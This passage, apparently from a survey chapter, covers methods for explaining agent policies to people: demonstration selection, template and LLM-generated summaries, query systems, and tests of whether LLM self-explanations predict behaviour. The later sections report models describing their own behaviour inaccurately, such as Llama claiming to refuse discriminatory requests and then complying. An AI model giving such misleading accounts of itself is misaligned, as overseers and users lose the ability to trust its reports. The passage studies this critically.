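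Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching). It aims to teach the range of weights under which the policy is optimal, which they call the policy's behavioural equivalence class. SCOT works like this:

1. Calculate the constraints that the complete policy places on the weights.
2. Discard any constraint that the others already imply, such as *m* ≤ 6 above.
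3. Generate possible demonstrations and find out which constraints each one conveys.
4. Choose the demonstration that conveys the most constraints still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

In 20 random gridworlds of 81 cells each, SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a simulated learner then picked the wrong action in only 0.7% of states. An earlier method added examples until its estimate of the learner's uncertainty stopped falling. It chose between five and nine pairs, and the learner then picked the wrong action in 19% to 31% of states.

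All of this assumes that the agent pursues its goals competently, and a badly trained agent doesn't. A viewer who sees the second warehouse robot drive on past someone may wrongly conclude that it weighed the danger against the risk of a flat battery.

### A learner who copies similar cases

Someone can also predict an agent's actions without any idea of its goals, by remembering what it did in a similar situation and expecting the same again. Imitation learning models this way of predicting. In Lage and colleagues' version, every state is a point in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. The model predicts the actions in unseen states by spreading the actions in the examples along these links.

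To choose an example for this learner, the program tries each remaining state, works out what the learner would then predict everywhere else, and keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set of examples that teaches an imitator perfectly is NP-hard even when the imitator uses a simple linear rule, so no known method is fast on every large case. The paper also offers an efficient approximation.

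People who infer goals and people who imitate need different examples. The third muddy delivery is redundant for someone who infers goals, but it may be the closest case an imitator can copy when they later meet a six-step detour. The warehouse robot's exception can mislead imitators. When a person is near, a state with the battery at level 2 looks almost the same as one with the battery at level 1, so an imitator who has seen the robot wait at level 2 will wrongly expect it to wait at level 1.

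A program that looks for such errors would have an advantage over HIGHLIGHTS because it compares the learner's predictions with the agent's actions and doesn't use the agent's Q-values. It could therefore select the second warehouse robot's dangerous case even though the robot's Q-values give that case little importance, provided that the program checks that state and ρ gives it enough weight.

### Matching the examples to the learner

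Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a designer assumes the wrong kind of learner. They used three simulated tasks:

- a 9 × 9 gridworld in which the colour of a cell determines its reward
- a small Pac-Man maze with one food pellet and one ghost
- an HIV treatment simulator, in which the agent reads six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give, if any

For each task, they chose one set of examples for a simulated learner that imitates and another for one that infers goals, then gave each set to both learners. Each set contained 24 states, or 12 for Pac-Man.

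When each learner was given examples chosen for its own way of reasoning, imitators predicted actions more accurately than goal-inferrers in the HIV task and Pac-Man, but less accurately in the gridworld. Learners generally did best with the examples chosen for them, and often much worse with the others. There were exceptions, such as in Pac-Man, where the goal-inferrer did about as well with the imitator's examples as with its own.

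The researchers then recruited 147 people for the HIV and gridworld tasks. They disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. Each participant saw one summary, which stayed on the screen, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Here are the shares of correct answers, with those of the simulated learners on the same nine questions:

| Task | Examples chosen for | Simulated imitator | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
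|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitator | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Goal-inferrer | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gridworld | Imitator | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld | Goal-inferrer | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the gridworld.

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the imitator's examples, though they got only about one more answer right out of nine. Their accounts of how they made their predictions fit this result, since 78% of participants described comparing the new patients with those in the summary and only one described working out what the treatments were for. The layout may also have contributed. The imitator's examples were 12 separate patient states, while the goal-inferrer's were four runs of three consecutive states, which probably gave people fewer distinct cases to compare.

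In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no difference. 27% of participants described reasoning about goals, 15% described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The 20 people who reasoned about goals got 66% of their answers right, compared with 27% for the 11 who copied. But those who reasoned about goals did no better with the examples chosen for people who infer goals.

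People did much worse than the simulated learners given matching examples. Some used features that the models left out. Participants in the gridworld knew that the agent responded only to the colours of the cells, but some still thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. These habits may occasionally have helped, since people in the gridworld did better than the simulated learners given the wrong examples.

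The experiment gives good evidence that a summary can be excellent for an algorithm and poor for people. The evidence that matching the user model helps people is weaker, because it comes from one task and each condition used a single summary. A mismatch also lowered the simulated imitator's score more on the nine HIV questions than over all the states left out of the summary, where the imitator scored 0.89 with its own examples and 0.76 with the goal-inferrer's.

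### When people reason about goals

Goal-based reasoning was much more common in a later experiment, reported in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025). Narayan borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils who explain and correct wrong answers often remember the material better. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two simulated robots, one that delivered a package around mud and recharging points and another that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step.

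Everyone saw the same correct demonstrations, answered practice questions on the same new layouts and received feedback on mistakes. Fourteen people only predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained their prediction in writing. The other 12 saw a wrong route, explained the error, then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes reflected common mistakes from an earlier study. All participants took a test straight afterwards, and 30 took another 24 to 36 hours later.

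The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about performance, retention, perceived understanding and mental effort. Between the two tests, the average number of correct routes rose in the groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't. Narayan presents this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were far from significant (*p* = 0.59 for correct routes), and only 8 to 12 people from each group returned for the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

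The written explanations are more informative. Two coders sorted 363 of them by whether the person referred to costs and trade-offs, copied an earlier example, restated the task or did something else. They agreed on 78% of the explanations that both coded. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs and only two mostly copied. Those 15 also performed better than most of the others.

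Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as goal-inferrers. It is, for tasks like these, but both robots were crossing small grids, where anyone can count the steps of a detour. People in the HIV task couldn't work out what a drug would do to six disguised biomarkers, so knowing the agent's goal would have helped them little. The researchers also chose the demonstrations with goal-inferrers in mind, and asking people to explain an error may have prompted them to think about costs. The better scores also don't prove that reasoning about goals causes success, since people who already understood the robot would find it easier to write about its trade-offs.

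### Starting from what the user already believes

The methods so far mostly treat the learner as a blank slate, but a supervisor who has worked with other robots will arrive with expectations. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), propose choosing demonstrations according to what the user currently believes about the agent's rewards. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it represents this belief as probabilities and updates them with each demonstration. It scores an action *a* in state *s* as follows:

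score = *P*(*a* | *s*, true reward) ÷ average of *P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) over rewards *R* drawn from the user's belief

The score is high when the agent would probably take an action that the user doesn't expect. Suppose a person is near the warehouse robot and its battery is at the lowest level. If the robot drives on with a probability of 0.99 under the true reward, but the supervisor's beliefs imply a probability of 0.1, the score is 9.9. If the robot waits when its battery is healthy, and she expects this with a probability of 0.95, the score is only about 1.04. The method then plans a run with a high total score, so the demonstration takes her through situations that would correct her beliefs.

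Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this in one small gridworld with three goals, where the demonstrations brought a simulated user's beliefs closer to the true rewards. They haven't yet tested the demonstrations on people.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested a related idea on people. Their program tracks which weights a learner could still think possible, then shows the demonstration that differs most from what those weights predict. For example, after the first muddy delivery, the learner knows that mud carries a penalty and may expect the robot to take a long detour around it, so the program shows the robot driving through it. The standard method compares each demonstration with routes that differ from it by a single action, but people would seldom think of those routes.

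Lee and colleagues asked 216 people to predict routes in three tasks. People who saw the surprising demonstrations did better on hard questions (44% correct against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), with no significant difference overall. They also reported more mental effort. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected.

By the end of each lesson, all the sets of demonstrations had narrowed the possible weights by the same amount, so a perfect reasoner would have learned equally from any of them. People's results still depended on which set they saw, and across all groups they got only 40% of the hard questions right.

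### Finding out how an audience reasons

To get a first idea of how an audience reasons, a designer can show a draft summary to a few people and ask them to predict the agent's next action and explain why. An answer like "It did this in the third picture" suggests copying, while "the detour would be worse than the mud" suggests reasoning about goals. Two people should classify the answers independently. Optional comments at the end may not be enough, since 58% of the comments Lage and colleagues collected for their gridworld were too vague to use.

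The designer can check which kind of learner people resemble by including prediction questions on which the two kinds would disagree. For the muddy robot, one question could repeat the layout of the first example but add a wall that lengthens the detour from two steps to four. Someone copying the first example will predict the detour, but someone who has worked out the penalty for mud will predict that the robot drives through it. It takes several such questions to separate reasoning from guesswork. If neither kind of learner matches people's answers well, people may be relying on something else, such as where the robot is on the screen.

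Teaching can also adapt to the learner's mistakes. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used a program that tracked many beliefs each learner might hold about the robot's rewards. When a learner predicted a wrong route, the program gave more weight to the beliefs that would explain the mistake, then chose another demonstration and more questions to correct it.

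An experiment with 206 people measured regret, the reward lost by following a person's predicted route instead of the robot's. Average regret was 0.24 with this adaptive teaching, 43% lower than the 0.42 with demonstrations chosen in advance, although the typical number of demonstrations and questions was the same. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks. A version that gave feedback on mistakes but no further demonstrations had an average regret between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either. The program still relies on the assumption that people infer goals, so it can identify which goals they have inferred but not whether they are reasoning about goals at all.

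Many explanations have to work for a mixed audience without this kind of interaction. The designer can then choose a few examples that show the agent's main trade-offs and add the cases that an imitator would get wrong. For the warehouse robot, that means showing it wait for a person with the battery at level 2 and, side by side with that, drive on with the battery at level 1. From this pair, a goal-inferrer can see that the robot treats a flat battery as worse than moving near someone, and an imitator has the right case to copy.

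## Summarising a policy in words

If one clip shows the warehouse robot waiting at battery level 2 and another shows it driving on at level 1, viewers have to work out the rule themselves. A sentence can state the rule directly, but then whoever produces it has to generalise from examples, and readers can't check those examples to see if one is missing. For years, these sentences usually came from programs that filled in templates. Researchers now also use large language models, whose text is more fluent but harder to check.

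### Templates and graphs

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, designed a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions from the people who work with it. The system relies on predicates, which are statements about a state that are either true or false, such as "a person is near". To answer "When do you wait?", it works roughly like this:

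1. Find the states in which the robot waits.
2. Describe each one by which predicates are true and which are false.
3. Look for a short logical expression that covers these states.
4. Insert the expression into a template sentence.

Suppose an engineer gives the system three predicates for the warehouse robot: a person is near, the robot is carrying a parcel, and the battery is at its lowest level. The robot waits in two of the eight possible combinations, which differ only in whether it is carrying a parcel. The system therefore leaves out the parcel predicate and answers, "I wait when a person is near and my battery is not at its lowest level," which is correct in every state.

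Suppose the engineer had instead supplied "the battery is low", which covers levels 1 and 2. When a person is near, the robot waits at level 2 and drives on at level 1, so "a person is near and the battery is low" would appear in the answers to both "When do you wait?" and "When do you move?" *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists such duplicates among the method's weaknesses. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of predicates. In the paper's tests on two standard problems, the method gave no answer because every combination of predicates occurred with one or more of the actions, which left no condition to report.

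These templates describe when the agent acts but not what happens next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, show the sequence with an abstract policy graph. The graph groups similar states into "abstract states" and connects them with arrows, each labelled with the probability of that transition. A reader can follow the most common routes, look for loops and estimate where the agent will go. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the size of these explanations grew only linearly while the number of states grew exponentially, but the evaluation was purely computational. A later method, CAPS, makes such graphs easier to read. According to Saulières, it attaches a sentence to each abstract state and highlights the most important ones.

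The probabilities can mislead, because each is an average over all the states in a group. In a graph for the warehouse robot, an arrow might lead from "waiting for a person" to "delivering" with a probability of 0.8 and another to "going to charge" with a probability of 0.2. If the robot was on its way to the dock when it stopped, it will carry on to the dock every time, so its choice isn't random. The graph loses this information because its probabilities depend only on the current group.

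### From a log to a summary

SySLLM, the method presented in *From Actions to Words*, uses a language model to find the patterns as well as to write the text. It works in five steps:

1. Run the agent and turn each observation and action into words. A caption might read "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", followed by "move forward".
2. Store the captions in a log, along with the rewards and the number of the episode, which is one complete run of the task.
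3. Give the log to a language model, with a description of the environment and the agent's task and an instruction to summarise the policy concisely.
4. If the log is too long for the model, split it into parts, summarise each part, then summarise the summaries.
5. Generate several candidate summaries and choose one.

To choose a candidate, the method converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages these lists to find the centre. It ranks the candidates by their distance from the centre and takes the middle one, which is the fifth closest if there are ten. The reasoning is that candidates near the centre are general and those farther out are more specific, so the middle one is a compromise. When the log has to be split, the method repeats this selection at every stage.

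A rare exception reaches the final summary only if all five steps preserve it. Suppose the warehouse robot drives past someone in one of 50 logged trips. If the caption gives the battery only as "low", the model can't identify what was different about that trip. If the log is split, the summary of one part has to mention the event and the final summary has to keep it. If only one of ten candidates mentions it, that candidate will probably be far from the centre and so won't be selected. The method compares the candidates only with one another, not with the policy, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

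The researchers wrote rules to produce the captions, which was practical because their environments were simple. Seven agents moved around small grids in MiniGrid, where they found keys, opened doors and avoided lava. Two more played Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced two and a half years before the paper appeared at a conference in May 2026. A current model might extract more from the same log, but it would still depend on what the captions contain.

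### Agreement with experts

To test SySLLM's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, counting a partial match as half. Recall is the share of the students' claims that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the students' summaries supported.

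Across eight agents, the average recall was 0.840 and the average precision was 0.839. The summaries of four agents scored below 0.8 on at least one measure, although the paper describes both measures as "consistently above 0.8". Recall was lowest, at 0.687, for an agent that had learned to find a key and unlock a door. The experts also differed a good deal from one another. SySLLM's summary of the key-and-door agent contained half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

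All the experts rejected the claim that an agent crossing a room with walls in it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." The agent receives a view of its surroundings at every step, whatever it does, and has no separate action for checking. The claim describes how a person would behave in the agent's place, although it is worded as an observation.

These scores are good evidence that SySLLM's summaries include much of what a knowledgeable viewer would notice in two minutes. They are weaker evidence that the summaries are true of the policy, because the experts never examined the policy itself. If another employee had watched the warehouse robot on the same few days, they would probably have agreed with the colleague's whole sentence. The sentence would then have scored 1.0 for both recall and precision, even though it was wrong in 200 states.

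### Preference and accuracy

The same paper reports a study that compared SySLLM's text with video clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The study recruited 200 people and kept 192 after exclusions. It used three agents that had to unlock a door. One could see a 7 × 7 area and succeeded 93% of the time, one could see a 3 × 3 area and succeeded 77% of the time, and one acted at random and never succeeded.

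In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, rated both kinds of summary and chose the one that better reflected the policy. 75.5% of participants preferred the text summary, which also scored higher on average on all eight qualities they rated.

In the second task, each participant received a summary as either text or clips, and had to pick out the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the agent with the 3 × 3 view, the text group was significantly more confident. The second task therefore doesn't support inferring from the preference result that text helps people understand agents better.

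Participants' comments suggest that they preferred the text partly because it gave reasons for the agent's behaviour. One person, who had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners, wrote that "The summary explains why." But the log contains only observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the summary is the language model's guess.

The task was also fairly easy. An agent that acts at random looks very different from one that heads for the key, so telling them apart doesn't require the detailed knowledge a worker needs to predict a robot's next move.

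### Summaries for teams

A team of agents is harder to summarise than a single agent, because a reader also needs to know which agents work together and which tasks must wait for others. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only what is near it. These teams have no shared clock to record the order of events across agents.

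Their method starts with the list of tasks that each agent completed in one run. Suppose robot 1 delivered parcel A, robot 2 delivered parcel B, and both then helped to lift a crate. The method merges the two lists wherever they contain the same task. The result is a Hasse diagram, a chart in which arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones. Here, arrows lead from A and B to the crate, but no arrow connects A and B, because the lists don't show which came first. The method then deletes any arrow that the others already imply.

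For the user study, the researchers turned the diagrams into a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules, covering the three most common plans in 100 runs. Twenty people used these summaries and, for comparison, a separate policy graph for each agent, placed side by side. They answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference. They rated the two about the same, except that the new summaries scored slightly higher for completeness.

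Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram is correct and complete, but only for a single run. In their largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was typical. A rule such as "A comes before the crate" records an order that occurred, but readers may mistake it for one the team has to follow.

The researchers' second tool deals with part of this problem. It answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions and what they do next. Its answers use "must" for conditions that the diagrams establish and "may" where the order of events is unclear. For example, task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also have to be complete. In a study with 21 people, these answers led to significantly better predictions for all three kinds of question than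 answers that listed only definite conditions. But caution can make an answer useless. For a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the tool found 153 possible conditions and no definite ones.

### Letting users ask

A summary covers what its writer thought readers would need, and some researchers have built systems that let users ask about the rest. These systems differ in which questions they allow and in how much of the answer a language model writes.

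*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer users' questions about an agent's decisions. A user can ask which measurements influenced a decision, what the agent expects to happen, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. One model chooses the analysis tool, and another explains the resulting charts. Three more write, check and repair any code needed to answer the question, such as code that simulates a simple on-off controller in the agent's place.

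Users can also ask what would happen if the agent behaved more "conservatively". The system translates the word into a number, such as 0.3, then moves each control setting only 30% of the way from its previous value towards the one the agent chose. This makes a vague question answerable, but users should see the number, since they may have meant something else by "conservatively".

Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four simulated tanks. With the best model and a few worked examples, it matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of analysis. The figure doesn't measure whether its answers were correct. The researchers judged a few of the written explanations themselves and didn't test them on users. The system explains only particular decisions, so it can't yet answer a question such as "When does the robot drive past people?"

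Terra and colleagues answer questions of that kind, but use the language model only to interpret them. Their example agent adjusts the angle of mobile phone antennas. The system turns a question such as "When will you uptilt?" into a query to a database of the agent's past states and actions. A separate program clusters the matching records, finds the conditions that the common cases in each cluster share, and puts them into a template. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the answers, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting it.

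The first condition in the answer about antennas is that interference is below medium, throughput is low and three other measurements are in certain ranges. It is followed by an unexplained "(19.31%)". This could be the share of upward tilts that happen when the condition holds, or the share of cases meeting the condition in which the agent tilts upwards. An operator would draw different conclusions from each.

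No users took part in the tests. The researchers converted the answers into rules and compared the rules' actions with the agent's. For the antennas, their best version agreed with the agent in about 80% of the recorded states. The rules matched the agent best when the system kept only the most common 70% of the records in each cluster. The researchers regard the discarded records as probable outliers, but these would include the warehouse robot's behaviour on a flat battery.

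*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) answers users with clips instead of text. The system searches recorded runs for clips that match a user's description. For a simulated car, the user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should stay the same or change in between. A user could ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The researchers first let people describe clips in their own words, but many requests, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log," were too ambiguous to search for.

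In the first of two studies, 38 members of the public matched queries with clips or descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring what had to stay the same or change during the clip.

The second study asked 13 graduate students to find a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, then tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Amitai and colleagues report that the ASQ-IT users did better and that they formed and tested their own theories, but the groups were very small. One participant had to be told that the system shows only clips that match the query, so it can't show the agent trying and failing to do what the query describes. If a supervisor searches for clips of the warehouse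 robot passing someone while its battery is flat and finds none, the robot may behave safely, or the situation may never have come up in the recordings.

Question-answering works best alongside a summary that names the known exceptions, since users can't ask about a situation they have never thought of.

### How fluent text goes wrong

Invented intentions are the hardest errors to detect because the behaviour they are meant to explain is real. SySLLM's summary of an agent in a room with lava reads "The agent consistently avoids lava, demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards." The first half describes the agent's actions, but the log doesn't show awareness, since an agent that had memorised a safe route would produce the same log.

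A language model could make the same mistake about the second warehouse robot, which drives past people on a flat battery without having learned that this is dangerous. If the model wrote that the robot "weighs the danger to people against the risk of being stranded", a manager might leave the robot in service when it needs retraining.

Another problem is that words such as "always" and "consistently" present what happened in a sample as a rule. *From Actions to Words* cites an agent's 93% success rate as evidence that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent that went to the farthest key first could also succeed 93% of the time. Supporting the claim would require counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door. Replacing "always" with "usually" makes a sentence more likely to be true but doesn't help readers recognise the exceptions.

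A summary can also describe what the designer intended rather than what the agent does. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people teach a simulated racing car through instructions and demonstrations. A language model turns the instructions into the structure of a policy and describes that structure to users in English as a summary of the car's strategy. The model writes this summary before training sets the final weights, so the summary can show which measurements affect the steering but not how the trained car will take a bend.

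Here are some ways in which a summary of the original warehouse robot could go wrong:

| Wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It respects people's space" | Suggests a motive that would apply in every situation | "It waits when its sensor registers a person, unless its battery is at the lowest level" |
| "It always waits for people" | Turns a few days of watching into a rule | "It waited all 60 times we saw it meet someone" |
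| "It usually waits for people" | True, but the worker can't tell when it won't | "It waits unless its battery light is red" |
| "It waits for people to pass" | Suggests that it can tell which way they are walking | "It waits while its sensor registers a person" |

### Rewriting the robot's summary

The colleague's original sentence was "It waits if a person is near, otherwise goes to charge if the battery is low, otherwise delivers." The colleague could have improved it without learning anything new about the robot, just by adding what the sentence was based on:

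"Over three days, I saw the robot meet someone 60 times, and it waited every time. Its battery was never at the lowest level when this happened, so I don't know what it would do then. When nobody was near, it went to charge if the battery was low and otherwise made deliveries."

This version doesn't contain the exception, but the worker can see from it where one might be. Whether 60 meetings are enough to rely on depends on how rare the dangerous cases are and how serious a mistake would be.

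An engineer with access to the whole policy can go further. If the robot has a light that turns red when the battery reaches its lowest level, the summary could read:

"The robot waits if its sensor registers a person nearby, **unless its battery light is red. Then it will drive on towards the dock even if you are in the way.** When nobody is near, it goes to charge if the battery is low and otherwise makes deliveries. On 3 March, we checked the waiting rule against all 4,000 situations in the robot's policy. We did not test whether the sensor detects people reliably. This summary does not apply if the robot has been retrained since then."

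The exception comes straight after the rule it limits, because a worker might stop reading after learning that the robot waits. The exception also depends on something the worker can see from the aisle. The sentences about evidence are mainly for the supervisor, who has to know when the summary is out of date. They separate what the robot chooses to do, which the engineer checked in full, from what its sensor detects, which nobody has tested. The summary doesn't explain why the robot drives on, because the worker doesn't need a reason to stay out of the way. If the supervisor wants one, the engineer should take it from the robot's Q-values, because an explanation from a language model given only the log would be a guess.

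## Asking a language model to describe its own behaviour

The warehouse robot can't answer questions about its policy, so somebody else has to describe it. Users of an agent built on a language model can ask the agent itself, and it will usually reply with a fluent account of what it does and why. That account may not help anyone predict what the agent will do, and researchers have only recently begun to measure whether it does.

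### The policy of a language-model agent

A language model takes in a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To turn it into an agent, developers add written instructions and tools, such as a program that looks up orders or sends emails. The context then also includes the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, and the model outputs either a reply or another tool call. The context serves as the state, and the model, instructions and tools together determine what the agent does in each state. Rewriting one line of the instructions can therefore change the agent's policy without retraining the model.

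The model's weights, the instructions, the tool definitions and the settings for choosing words from the model's probabilities together describe this policy completely. Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, has about 32 billion weights. Reading them at two seconds each would take about 2,000 years, and the reader would still have to do the model's arithmetic to find out how the agent would respond to a single email.

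Asking the model is much quicker, and users already know how to do it, as *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) points out. But a question such as "How do you handle refunds?" is just another input to the model's policy, and the answer is another output. Developers usually train a model to give good replies to one prompt at a time, so it can learn to give plausible answers about its behaviour that don't match what it does.

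### Three texts that look like the policy

Suppose the warehouse company uses such an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. A manager who wants to know how it handles refunds might find any of these:

| Text | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement of intended behaviour | "The agent checks the order before paying a refund" | What the developer wanted |
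| The agent's own description | "I always check the order before I pay a refund" | What the model writes when someone asks |
| A summary of logged actions | "In March, it paid 1,000 refunds and checked the order for 940 of them" | What the agent did in the cases that came up |

Only the summary of the log shows the 60 unchecked refunds. However, it can't cover situations that didn't arise in March, and a language model that writes such a summary can add errors. The agreement between the other two texts is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the agent may be repeating the developer's statement if that statement is part of its instructions.

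Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination. But when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote the argument.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

One such contradiction shows that a description can be wrong, but not how useful descriptions are in general. To measure that, researchers use counterfactual simulation, which works like this:

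1. Give the model a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Change the question slightly, for example by making the patient older.
3. Show a predictor the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and ask how the model will answer the changed one. The predictor can be a person or another model.
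4. Ask for the same prediction with the explanation included.
5. Put the changed question to the model and compare its answer with both predictions.

This measures the explanation's simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model. The prediction made without the explanation is essential as a baseline, because a predictor can often guess that a small change won't alter the answer.

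Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the result as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they add 10 of the 30 missing percentage points, a normalised gain of 33%.

The changed question has to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

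### Evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Each question, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, had two possible answers, and the questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

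A sensible explanation might help even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (a Claude model's for a GPT-5 model's, for example). The models' own explanations consistently did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The comparison supports this, but the advantage is small, since the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit for every family of models.

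Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas of this kind, with a normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

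Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore isn't enough to establish whether an explanation is faithful. This randomness explains only part of why predictions fall short of a perfect score. Mayne and colleagues repeatedly asked two models the same questions and calculated that a perfect predictor would have achieved a normalised gain of 78% for one and 91% for the other. Actual predictors given the models' explanations achieved about 35% for each.

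### People gained confidence more than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the same kind of test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, the follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might be "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

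Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may have come from considering the question a second time, since the explanations always came in the second round. Even so, a manager who becomes much surer of what an agent will do but hardly any better at predicting it is probably worse off. Sun (2026) similarly warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable and persuasive explanation can create unjustified confidence if it doesn't reflect how the model decided.

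The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they did best when the explanation stated a criterion that also decided the follow-up question. If the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Sometimes a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct first guess. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and thought it settled what GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

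Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges instead of people. Explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. The judges first had to decide whether they had enough information to make a prediction, so part of this gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random. A large gain for a model judge is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a person.

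### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted evidence

Users don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself. Feature attribution finds the parts of the input that most affected the answer, in some methods by altering parts of the input and seeing how the answer changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared attributions with explanations written by the models. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. GPT-5-mini made the predictions. These are the ranges of improvement across the three models:

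| Explanation given to the judge | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewrite of the most influential evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

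The fluent rewrite did much worse than a fixed template that quoted the influential sentence, so good prose doesn't show that an explanation is useful. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the task, because in the January study such reasoning was no better than a justification written afterwards.

Much of the information in the reasoning was also about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Its reasoning therefore tells users much less about how Llama differs from other models than the 24.0-point improvement suggests.

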